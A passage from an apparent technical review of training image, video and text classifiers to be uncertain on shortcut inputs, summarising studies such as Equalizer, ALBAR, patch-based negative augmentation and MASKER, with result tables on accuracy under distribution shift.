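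The same experiments show how much a mask's outline can reveal, as with the cow-shaped hole. A network that saw only the shapes of the masks, with no image pixels, classified nearly 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. These masks covered the pixels that had most influenced another classifier, so they probably revealed more than a simple box would.

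A network's responses to damaged inputs can also improve while its internal features stay the same. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a brain-scan classifier that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumor visible. They reduced this bias by freezing the classifier and training a single linear layer on its outputs. The correction worked better when they used a separate layer for each proportion of missing input. They were trying to preserve the original answer, not to produce doubt.

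Two studies of text come closer to uniform-target training. Both used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Scrambling the words destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary, the suspected shortcut. Patch scrambling does something similar to images. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa to have high entropy on scrambled sentences from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The study then scrambled each test example up to 100 times and measured the share of examples for which at least one version still got the correct label. That share fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would score if it gave every scrambled example the same label.

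Accuracy on intact MNLI sentences barely changed, rising from 90.5% to 90.8%. On three harder sets from a different source, it rose from 45.6% to 47.0% on one and fell on the other two, from 27.1% to 25.8% and from 26.8% to 24.3%. The training greatly changed the model's behaviour on scrambled sentences but left its accuracy on intact ones almost unchanged, as the escape predicts.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, got similar results with several kinds of damage, including sorted, deleted and repeated words. After training with an entropy term, a confidence threshold identified 89% of the damaged MNLI examples, while ordinary accuracy fell by about one point. Adding an explicit "invalid" class raised detection to 97%. What the models learned from one kind of damage could transfer to others. Label smoothing, by contrast, roughly halved the calibration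 error on intact examples but had almost no effect on reordered ones, where the model kept its original prediction 81.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% without smoothing.

Neither study proves that the models learned to be unsure about damaged inputs without changing how they handle intact ones. Gupta and colleagues also trained a model only on scrambled sentences, and it was about 97% as accurate on intact MNLI examples as a normally trained model. Word order evidently matters little on that test, so a model could learn to rely on it more without scoring higher. A decisive test would need intact sentences in which the vocabulary points to one answer and the grammar to another.

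A developer can make the escape harder by damaging some training inputs without removing the core evidence, and keeping their true labels. In the toy problem, the developer would paint over a patch of grass and leave the cow, so that paint no longer indicates when to be unsure. Networks can adapt to this kind of training. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing, masking changed its predictions much less often. But the network could still use the absence of an animal as its cue to be unsure. Low confidence on shortcut inputs, even new ones, is therefore no evidence that the method has worked. Showing that it has worked requires measuring accuracy on intact inputs with conflicting cues.

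### Is an even split the right target?

Setting the background's weight to zero amounts to assuming that it will match the animal half the time. If a developer expected 60% instead, the ideal weight would be log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This would change the probabilities but not the answers, since the outline would still decide the answer whenever the two disagreed. In the toy problem, a zero weight loses no accuracy at any match rate between 20% and 80%, so zero is a reasonable choice when the developer knows only that the shortcut is unreliable. If the match rate stays at 90%, however, a zero weight lowers accuracy by 10 points.

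A class-frequency target assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data instead of $1/K$, so the two targets differ only when the classes are unequal in size. In the additive classifier, the class-frequency target also forces the background weight to zero, but $b$ becomes the log-odds of the more common class.

Suppose 70% of the animals are cows. With a camel-like outline, the class-frequency target leads to a probability of 0.37 for cow, which is correct for the training data, while the uniform target leads to 0.20. Both classifiers answer "camel". If 90% are cows, the answers differ as well. The class-frequency version says "cow" every time and scores 90%, while the uniform version follows the outline and scores 80%. In a new place with equal numbers of both animals, they would score 50% and 80%. The uniform target thus discards the class proportions as well as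 the shortcut, which helps only if those proportions change. (If the paint adds its own constant, the classifier can cancel $b$ on painted photographs and keep it on intact ones, and the difference disappears.)

Sridhar and colleagues also use class frequencies as their standard, measuring bias by comparing the mix of predicted classes on masked inputs with the mix on clean ones. This is a much weaker requirement than a class-frequency target on each input. A classifier that always followed the background could pass it, as long as it predicted each class equally often with and without the mask.

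*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) makes the most general argument for an even split. It argues that no single feature should carry information about the label in a language-understanding task. If $x_i$ indicates whether a word is present, $p(y\mid x_i)$ should be uniform. The paper calls tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and it treats any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. For example, the word "amazing" alone should not indicate whether a film review is positive, because the sentence might contain a negation or be sarcastic.

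Real datasets don't meet this condition. In the paper's model of data collection, people discard negative examples containing a given word with probability $r$, so $1/(2-r)$ of the remaining examples with that word are positive. With $r=0.5$, that is 67% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

Gardner and colleagues also tested trained models on single-word inputs, which are effectively shortcut inputs. For each class in SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with the class and the 50 least associated. The average predicted probability of the class was higher for the first group, by 14.7 points for "entailment", 12.5 points for "contradiction" and 7.9 points for "neutral". They warn that such unnatural inputs may not fully reflect how a model treats the same words in context,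 and this warning also applies to training on them.

They also concede that "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. Their argument for uniformity applies to tests of whether a machine understands language. For a developer who wants accuracy in a new setting, it matters whether a particular correlation still holds there.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, studies this with a small artificial grammar that generates reviews such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". He first notes that uniformity can be relaxed to independence between word and label, which corresponds to the class-frequency target. In the grammar, a setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the food predicts the verdict, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is $(1+\alpha)/2$. This share is 90% at $\alpha=0.8$ and falls to 10% if $\alpha$ becomes −0.8 in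 a town that dislikes pizza, the same reversal as in the toy problem. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given review would never change its verdict.

"Delicious" also predicts a positive review, but it does so because it helps determine the verdict. That correlation would break only if the word changed its meaning or if people began to negate it far more often. For every word in the grammar to be uninformative, half of the positive reviews would have to take the form "isn't disappointing" and half of the negative ones "isn't delicious". Even then, deleting the "isn't" would reverse the verdict. A word can therefore be relevant even if it is statistically independent of the verdict, and not every correlated word is a harmful shortcut. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful shortcuts takes knowledge of the task. For uniform-target training, this means applying the target to "pizza"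 but not to "delicious".

Negation is harder to classify. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates cues that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from cues that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "not". Removing a necessary cue is likely to change a sentence's correct label, but adding the cue to another sentence doesn't reliably give that sentence the original label. When the researchers removed information about necessary cues from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

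A uniform target on "not" alone is reasonable, because the word by itself doesn't indicate a label. But the model needs the word to interpret the rest of the sentence, so its weight shouldn't be zero. An additive classifier can't meet the target and still use "not". A network can, by letting the effect of "not" depend on the words around it. In the same way, a network can use the grass only when there is an animal in the picture.

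## Does it make image and video models more accurate under shift?

In image and video experiments, training for doubt has usually improved accuracy under shift slightly. When researchers measured the effect of the doubt term alone, the gain was typically about two points or less, even when accuracy on the shortcut inputs fell almost to chance. The image-captioning model Equalizer improved much more, but part of its gain came from captions that no longer mentioned gender.

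### Photographs with the person masked out

A captioning model describes a photograph one word at a time, and it can guess "man" or "woman" from the surroundings. In MSCOCO, a collection of photographs that each have five captions written by people, umbrellas and kitchens appear disproportionately with women, and snowboards and motorcycles with men. Men outnumber women by about three to one in the part of MSCOCO that *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used for Equalizer.

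They made shortcut inputs by filling each person's outline with the average colour of the photograph. (The outline can still show long hair or a skirt, the same flaw as a cow-shaped hole.) At the position where the human caption has "man" or "woman", the confusion loss on the masked photograph is

$$\big|\,p(\text{woman})-p(\text{man})\,\big|$$

A second loss, the confidence loss, applies to intact photographs. For a picture of a woman, it is

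$$\frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman})+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a picture of a man, the two words trade places. Suppose the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3. The confusion loss is then 0.3 if the woman is masked, and the confidence loss is 0.4 if she is visible. The full objective adds ten times the confusion loss and one times the confidence loss to the ordinary cross-entropy.

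The confusion loss is looser than a uniform target because it compares only the probabilities of two words. It is zero both when "man" and "woman" each have a probability of 0.35 and when each has 0.01 and "person" has nearly all the rest.

Burns and colleagues tested the model on photographs with the same three-to-one ratio and on a balanced set of 500 women and 500 men. They counted an error only when a caption named the wrong gender, so a caption that said "person" never counted as an error.

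| Training | Error, biased set | Error, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.83% | 19.30% |
| Women and men equally common in training | 12.85% | 18.30% |
| Tenfold weight on gender words | 13.56% | 16.30% |
| Confusion loss only | 9.62% | 13.90% |
| Confidence loss only | 7.57% | 10.10% |
| Both losses (Equalizer) | 7.02% | 8.10% |

The confidence loss, which uses no shortcut inputs, reduced error more than the confusion loss did. On the balanced set, the confusion loss cut error by 5.4 points on its own but by only 2.0 points when added to the confidence loss.

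The balanced set is also a mild shift. It changes the number of women, but because they are sampled at random, the usual share of them are still photographed in kitchens. A stricter test would use photographs in which the surroundings suggest the wrong gender.

A breakdown of the biased set shows where the errors went:

| Training | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
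|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Confusion loss only | 46.0% | 24.8% | 29.1% | 61.1% | 3.5% | 35.4% |
| Confidence loss only | 56.2% | 16.0% | 27.8% | 67.6% | 4.2% | 28.3% |
| Both losses | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

With the confusion loss alone, the model named women correctly no more often than before. For women, neutral words such as "person" replaced about ten percentage points of wrong answers, and for men they replaced about fourteen points of right answers. With women and men weighted equally, the share of captions with the right gender fell from 60.7% to 53.6%. Among captions that named a gender, the share that were right rose from 76% to 79%. The uncertainty trained on masked photographs did carry over to intact ones, but mostly by making the model avoid naming a gender.

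Users may want this caution. People often write "man" for a snowboarder whose face and body they can't see, so some neutral captions are arguably better than the human ones. Burns and colleagues also scored the models on three categories, counting a photograph as neutral if fewer than three of its five human captions mentioned gender. Equalizer was the most accurate model by that standard.

With both losses, women's correct captions did rise, from 46.3% to 57.4%. Most of that rise also appears with the confidence loss alone.

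Even on masked photographs, the model still wrote male words more often than female ones. The ratio was 3.45 after training with the confidence loss alone, 2.87 with the confusion loss, and 1.98 with both. This may be partly because the confusion loss is almost zero even if "man" is always slightly more likely than "woman" on masked photographs.

Results varied by object. In photographs with umbrellas, the error fell from 30.3% to 25.0% with the confusion loss and to 17.6% with both losses. In photographs with snowboards, it rose from 7.3% to 10.0% with the confusion loss and to 8.1% with both. There is some evidence that training with the confusion loss made the model rely more on the person in the photograph. Burns and colleagues covered one square of each photograph at a time to find the one that mattered most for the gender word. That square lay on the person 42.8% of the time after ordinary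 training and 47.8% with the confusion loss alone.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, retested Equalizer and also measured how much the other words in its captions reveal gender. They removed the gender words and trained a text classifier to guess the gender from what was left. From the classifier's score, they subtracted the score that the same procedure gave for human captions, so a positive difference means that the model adds bias of its own. Equalizer cut the gender error from 12.9% to 7.7%, similar to the original result, but raised the difference from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine models compared.

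They suggest that once Equalizer predicts a gender, it tends to add words associated with that gender, even when the photograph doesn't show the things they describe. Neither of its extra losses discourages this, since both act only on the gender words. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that this bias score can depend on which language model encodes the captions, but Equalizer raised the score with all three encoders that Hirota and colleagues tried.

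Their comparison also included OSCAR, a stronger captioning model trained without a loss of this kind, which named the wrong gender only 1.4% of the time. Better recognition of people can evidently reduce these errors more than Equalizer did, although OSCAR's captions also added bias (a difference of 9.2).

### Videos with the people masked out

*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* applied the idea to recognising actions in videos, such as swimming or dancing. It maximised entropy on videos with the people masked and added a scene-adversarial loss, in which a second classifier is trained to identify the type of scene from the network's internal features while the network is trained to make this harder. With both losses, the second classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

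The researchers trained a small video network this way on about 76,000 clips of 200 actions. They then removed its final layer, trained the rest further on other datasets, and compared the result with a network that went through the same steps without the extra losses.

| Target dataset | Task | Ordinary | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | Naming the action | 53.6% | 56.7% |
| UCF-101 | Naming the action | 83.5% | 84.5% |
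| Diving48 | Naming the dive | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| THUMOS-14 | Finding when an action happens | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| JHMDB | Finding where and when it happens | 32.5 | 34.5 |

The last two rows give mean average precision, a combined measure of how well the network finds and labels actions. All five results improved, but none of them measures accuracy under shift as defined here. The network was trained on labelled examples from each new dataset before the test, so it could learn that dataset's own shortcuts. The results show that the extra losses gave the network a better starting point for further training, but not how accurately the original classifier would label the same actions in new places.

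The researchers separated the two losses on HMDB-51, which has three standard divisions into training and test videos:

| Losses | Division 1 | Division 2 | Division 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.9% | 55.4% | 52.6% | 53.6% |
| Entropy on masked videos | 55.0% | 55.3% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Scene-adversarial | 56.4% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 56.2% |
| Both | 56.4% | 57.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

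The entropy term added 1.5 points by itself and 0.5 points when combined with the scene-adversarial loss. Nearly all of the 0.5-point gain came from the second division, where the entropy term alone had made no difference.

The gains were larger on datasets where the scene reveals less about the action. To measure how much the scene reveals, the researchers trained a classifier on scene features alone and took the logarithm of its accuracy divided by chance. This measure is log(59.7/1.0) = 4.09 for UCF-101 and 1.26 for Diving48, where every clip shows a similar pool. Its correlation with the relative improvement was −0.90. This is what we would expect if the network had stopped relying on scenery, but the seven data points come from only three datasets, and six of them are splits of the same two.

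### A retest with new backgrounds

*Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) built the missing test by cutting the people out of test videos and placing them, with their movement unchanged, in front of still images such as photographs of other places, computer-generated paintings and random stripes. The action usually remained recognisable: paid viewers confirmed the labelled action in 85% to 96% of these videos, depending on the dataset.

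The study then ran the whole method from *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* on newer networks. The table shows how accurately TSM (a convolutional network) and Video Swin-T (a small transformer) classified the videos with swapped backgrounds.

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary training | With both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | HMDB-51 | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| TSM | UCF-101 | 25.6% | 19.9% |
| TSM | Kinetics-400 | 37.4% | 37.0% |
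| Video Swin-T | HMDB-51 | 43.9% | 40.0% |
| Video Swin-T | UCF-101 | 42.3% | 39.3% |
| Video Swin-T | Kinetics-400 | 41.7% | 42.3% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. The method did no better on real videos of people performing actions in unusual places, where TSM's accuracy fell from 57.9% to 55.1% and Video Swin-T's barely changed, from 60.2% to 60.3%. The transfer result didn't clearly hold up either. When the researchers trained TSM on Kinetics-400 and added only a new linear classifier for HMDB-51, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.8%.

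I don't think these results show what the entropy term does by itself, because the study never ran it without the scene-adversarial loss. In the HMDB-51 and UCF-101 rows, the networks had already trained on Kinetics-400 before the extra losses were added. They may have been confident about backgrounds by then, and an entropy term has little effect on very confident predictions. But late timing can't explain the Kinetics-400 rows, where the losses applied throughout the video training and still made almost no difference.

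### Motionless clips

The clearest recent test, by Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) in *ALBAR*, uses a different shortcut input, made by repeating one frame of a clip for the clip's whole length. This keeps the background, the person and any objects but removes the movement, which they treat as the core evidence. The method needs no human detector and leaves no grey boxes.

They fine-tuned Video Swin-T on HMDB-51 with up to three extra losses. The first maximises entropy on the motionless clip. The second, a reversed cross-entropy, rewards the network for giving the true class a low probability on that clip. The third, a gradient penalty, limits how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the clip. They tested each combination on ordinary videos, videos with swapped backgrounds and motionless versions of the swapped videos.

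| Extra losses | Ordinary videos | Swapped backgrounds | Motionless clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 43.9% | 20.5% |
| Entropy | 71.6% | 46.0% | 3.0% |
| Reversed cross-entropy | 72.6% | 42.3% | 0.0% |
| Entropy and gradient penalty | 73.9% | 49.1% | 9.7% |
| All three | 72.8% | 53.5% | 1.5% |

The entropy term alone lowered accuracy on motionless clips to close to 2%, the rate expected from guessing among 51 classes. It raised accuracy on videos with swapped backgrounds by 2.1 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary videos by 2.4. In the earlier retest, the same baseline's accuracy on swapped backgrounds varied by about 0.8 points between runs, so the gain is probably real but small.

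Reversed cross-entropy did worse. It scored 0.0% on motionless clips, which is below chance, and a network can only avoid the right answer that reliably if it can still recognise it. Fioresi and colleagues found that the network kept the link between scene and action, then chose a wrong class with high confidence whenever the clip was motionless. The entropy term rules this out because it favours an even split across classes. But the network could still learn to detect motionless clips and spread its probability only on those, while classifying moving clips as before.

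The table also shows that the score on shortcut inputs reveals little about accuracy under shift, and that choosing between networks by that score can favor the worse one. Adding the gradient penalty to the entropy term worsened the score on motionless clips, where accuracy rose from 3.0% to 9.7%. But it also raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds by another three points and eliminated the loss of accuracy on ordinary videos.

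Accuracy also depended on which frame was repeated. With all three losses, accuracy on swapped backgrounds was 53.5% when the repeated frame came from the middle of the clip, 50.9% when it was the first frame and 49.5% when it was the last. The first and last frames often show something other than the action, so training the network to be unsure about them does less to discourage the shortcut it uses.

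The full method improved accuracy less on Kinetics-400 than on UCF-101, a much smaller dataset. On UCF-101, accuracy on videos with swapped backgrounds rose from 18.8% to 26.3%. Fioresi and colleagues first had to correct this test, in which people had been cut out in rectangular boxes that kept some of the original background, such as snow around a skier. On Kinetics-400, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 44.8% on swapped backgrounds and from 57.6% to 59.8% on real videos of actions in unusual places, but fell from 68.1% to 67.6% on ordinary videos.

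They also tried the full method on the Waterbirds photographs, using the original backgrounds, with no bird pasted in, as shortcut inputs. Accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, rose from 50.0% to 59.5%, and accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. The other two groups changed by half a point or less. This was a quick experiment without tuning, and it combined all three losses, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the entropy term. It is still closer to the example of the cow and the grass than any of the video tests, because the shortcut input contains neither a bird nor a hole where the bird was.

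Suppressing information from still frames can reduce accuracy when that information is useful. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) showed action classifiers only the people in each video, with the background removed. Background bias fell, but accuracy on ordinary videos also fell sharply, because the surroundings often help to identify an action. Fioresi and colleagues list the same issue as a limitation of their method, which assumes that nothing in a still frame should affect the prediction. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) instead separates static and dynamic information inside the network, using a scene-prediction loss.

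### Scrambled image patches

The most thorough experiment on still images involves vision transformers. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) altered photographs by shuffling square patches, rotating each patch by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or covering the centre with patches from the border. Vision transformers often recognise the resulting images, though people rarely can. One model classified 84% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, and 58% after their 32-pixel patches were shuffled. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right.

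Qin and colleagues tested whether the cues that survive shuffling are shortcuts by training a network only on shuffled photographs with their true labels, then testing it on intact ones. It scored 79.1% on ImageNet, 5 points below a normally trained network. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions of the same classes, it scored 17 points below the normal network, a loss of nearly half that network's accuracy. These cues are therefore almost enough to classify ordinary photographs, but are much less reliable for artwork.

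This diagnostic is a good way to check a suspected shortcut before training against it, but it uses a network trained on the shortcut alone. A normal network can combine local texture with overall shape, and texture may still help it under shift, so removing texture doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, even if texture fails when used alone.

Qin and colleagues used the uniform-target loss as defined at the start, usually with $\lambda=1.5$. They applied it during pretraining, the main training stage, and during fine-tuning, a shorter stage at higher resolution. Besides ImageNet-R, they tested on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to photographs, and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Each cell shows accuracy without and with the uniform-target loss.

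| Network and training | Scrambling | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Rotate | 72.5 → 72.9 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 46.7 → 47.9 | 19.4 → 19.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Rotate | 77.6 → 78.2 | 6.7 → 7.0 | 50.8 → 52.4 | 20.3 → 21.4 |
| ViT-B/16, RandAugment | Rotate | 79.1 → 79.3 | 7.2 → 8.1 | 55.2 → 56.4 | 23.0 → 23.8 |
| ViT-B/16, AugMix | Rotate | 78.8 → 79.1 | 7.7 → 8.2 | 57.8 → 58.5 | 24.9 → 25.7 |
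| ViT-B/16, RandAugment, larger pretraining set | Shuffle | 84.4 → 84.5 | 28.7 → 29.9 | 67.2 → 67.7 | 38.7 → 38.9 |

ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are networks of the same size that divide images into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. RandAugment and AugMix alter training photographs in ways that keep their labels correct. The larger pretraining set, ImageNet-21k, has about ten times as many images as the smaller one.

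The gains are small but consistent, and they come without any loss of ordinary accuracy. They persist under stronger augmentation, which suggests that the loss has an effect that augmentation doesn't. On corrupted photographs, the gains tend to grow with the severity of the corruption. With RandAugment and rotated patches, the gain was 0.7 points at the mildest of five levels, 1.8 at the fourth and 1.5 at the worst. Other changes to training improve accuracy much more. RandAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 50.8% to 55.2%, and the larger pretraining set raised it to 67.2%.

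Training on scrambled copies doubles the number of images in each step, so Qin and colleagues checked whether bigger batches explain the gain. A network trained with double the batch size and no scrambled images did worse, scoring 76.0% on ImageNet and 19.3% on ImageNet-R. This control is imperfect because doubling the batch size halves the number of updates over the same 300 passes through the data. Most of the comparisons also use single runs. The baseline with larger pretraining varied by at most 0.2 points across four runs, so gains of a point or more are unlikely to be luck, but the 0.2-point gain on ImageNet-R could be.

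The benefit of the uniform-target loss depended on the stage of training in which it was used. With RandAugment and shuffled patches, using the loss only in fine-tuning left accuracy at 55.3% on ImageNet-C and 23.0% on ImageNet-R, essentially the baseline. Using it only in pretraining gave 56.2% and 23.5%, about the same as using it in both stages. Perhaps brief fine-tuning mostly adjusts how the network responds to scrambled images, without changing the features it uses for intact ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, however, using the loss with shuffled patches only in fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.6% on ordinary images and from 74.6% to 77.0% on corrupted ones.

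### The contrastive alternative

Qin and colleagues prefer a contrastive loss to the uniform target for training on scrambled images. The contrastive loss works on the network's internal features instead of its probabilities. It pulls together the features of photographs from the same class, and pushes each photograph's features away from those of other classes and of the scrambled images.

Their own baselines show where the advantage comes from. These are the results for ViT-B/16 with RandAugment and rotated patches:

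| Extra loss | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 23.0% |
| Uniform target on scrambled images | 56.4% | 23.8% |
| Contrastive, without scrambled images | 57.6% | 24.7% |
| Contrastive, with scrambled images | 58.4% | 25.4% |

The contrastive loss beats the uniform target even without scrambled images. Adding them to the contrastive loss gains 0.8 and 0.7 points, slightly less than the 1.2 and 0.8 gained with the uniform target. A developer who wants the most accurate network has reason to follow the recommendation, but the contrastive loss's advantage isn't evidence that the uniform target makes poor use of the scrambled images. The effect of adding them can also vary between tests. With the larger pretraining set, adding shuffled images to the contrastive loss raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 29.7% to 30.8% but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 39.2% to 38.6%.

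These networks date from 2021, and no one appears to have published the same experiment on the leading vision models of 2025 or 2026. The gain on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R shrank as pretraining data increased, so it is unclear whether models at the newer scale would still benefit.

### Why the scrambled images change so much more

Training with any of these losses reduced accuracy on scrambled images to about 0.1% and raised accuracy under shift by about one percentage point. If the network had stopped using texture and other local cues, both accuracies should have changed a lot.

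After uniform-target training, ViT-B/16 relied less on texture in images with their patches in place, but it still favoured texture over shape. The test used pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among the pictures that the model assigned to one of those two classes, it chose the texture class 71.7% of the time after ordinary training and 66.5% after uniform-target training with rotated patches. With the larger pretraining set and shuffled patches, the share fell only from 57.5% to 56.4%.

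The network stopped answering by texture on scrambled images but mostly continued to do so on unscrambled ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the damage-detection escape, because shuffling or rotating patches leaves straight seams on a regular grid, and a network can learn to spot those seams more easily than it can learn a new way to recognise dogs. But the escape can't fully explain the results, because the preference for texture fell and accuracy under shift rose.

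Another reason is that the scrambled images aren't pure shortcut inputs. A shuffled photograph of a dog still contains fur, an eye and part of an ear, which are part of what makes it a picture of a dog. The network can't ignore the contents of the patches, because it has to assemble the shape from them. At most, it can learn to rely on them only when they are arranged sensibly. A network could score near chance on scrambled images either by checking for an ear above an eye or by checking for seams between patches, but only the first check would make it more accurate on a drawing.

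The shifted test sets also limit how much accuracy can improve. Heavy blur can hide a dog's outline as well as its fur, so even a network with no texture preference would get many of those pictures wrong. Qin and colleagues give examples of errors that the training fixed, such as a cartoon axolotl that the ordinary network labelled "goldfish", apparently because of its colour, but such errors may be only a small part of the total.

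Researchers disagree about whether a network should fail on scrambled images. *CODI* (2026), which trains vision transformers without labels, shuffles patches as a stress test and treats retaining more accuracy as a strength. Recognising a dog from scattered pieces could be useful when a fence hides most of the animal.

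## Does it make text classifiers more accurate under shift?

Few studies have trained text classifiers to be unsure about shortcut inputs and then measured their accuracy under shift. The largest gains came when sentiment classifiers were trained on one kind of review and tested on another, but choosing the shortcut words at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. The earliest text study didn't use shifted data.

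### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, wanted to know which words a model needs to keep its answer. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The importance of a word $x_i$ is the confidence that the model loses in its answer $y$ without that word:

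$$g(x_i\mid x)=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{-i})$$

The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and natural language inference (SNLI). Only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence was shortened, often to one or two words. For example, a model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla, with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was shortened to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

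When the questions were shortened, people's score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

This procedure finds inputs that lack core evidence, and nobody has to name a shortcut first. In one example, a paragraph said that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The procedure first removed "Broncos" from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", although it was the only word that showed which team the question was about. The model still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence.

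Feng and colleagues then trained the models further, maximising entropy on the shortened inputs and using the ordinary loss on intact ones.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words left before | Words left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4% | 78.0% | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| SNLI | 85.7% | 85.7% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| VQA | 61.6% | 61.5% | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The models now needed more words to give the same answers. The Tesla question could be shortened only to "spend Astor money on?", with a model confidence of 0.52. People also found the new shortened questions easier, scoring 51.6% on SQuAD and 51.9% on VQA.

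As a control, the researchers trained other models on inputs shortened to the same lengths by deleting random words. This improved neither accuracy nor the number of words left, so it mattered which words remained. But they measured accuracy only on ordinary validation data. They could have tested it under shift by asking where the Panthers practised, since a model that still ignored the team name would also answer "Stanford" to that question.

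### Keywords without their context

The main test of uniform-target training on shifted text is MASKER, by Moon and colleagues. It starts by training an ordinary classifier and recording its attention, the weight the network gives each word when it forms its summary of a document. The words with the most attention across the training set become the keywords. There are ten times as many keywords as classes, so 20 for classifying reviews as positive or negative. Selecting words that are common in one class and rare in the others takes less computation, but often yields uninformative strings such as "305".

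MASKER then trains a new classifier with two extra losses. For the first, it makes a copy of each document that keeps the keywords and drops every other word with a probability of 0.9, and it pushes the prediction on this copy towards the uniform target. For the second, it hides each keyword with a probability of 0.5 and trains the network to fill in the gaps from the surrounding words. In the tests under shift, the full objective was

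$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}+0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}+0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The reconstruction loss trains the network to use context, for instance by predicting from the rest of a review that the missing word is "delicious". It doesn't train the network to be unsure, so any gain from the full method could come from either loss.

Moon and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on one of three collections and tested them on the other two. The collections were IMDB (film reviews), SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and Fine Food (Amazon food reviews). With the language model BERT, the full method raised accuracy in all six transfers and changed accuracy on the original collection by at most 0.2 points. The largest gain was from Fine Food to SST-2, from 67.6% to 80.0%. (The paper's running text gives the starting point as 75.6%, which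 is the result for keyword reconstruction alone.) Two related models also improved on this transfer, RoBERTa from 78.5% to 83.8% and ALBERT from 71.7% to 83.3%.

The models also differ in classifier type, as the ordinary models use softmax, whereas MASKER uses a one-versus-rest classifier, which gives each class its own yes-or-no probability and can therefore reject all of them. The ablation separates the effect of this change from that of the two losses. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs, and the last column averages the six transfers.

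| Training | IMDB → SST-2 | IMDB → Food | SST-2 → IMDB | SST-2 → Food | Food → SST-2 | Food → IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax | 85.9 | 92.9 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 82.8 |
| Ordinary, one-versus-rest | 84.3 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 84.4 | 64.6 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Uniform target, attention keywords | 87.7 | 90.4 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| Uniform target, frequency keywords | 86.4 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
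| Uniform target, random keywords | 86.8 | 90.3 | 87.2 | 85.9 | 79.5 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| Reconstruction, attention keywords | 87.5 | 92.0 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 85.4 |
| Both losses, attention keywords | 88.0 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 80.0 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

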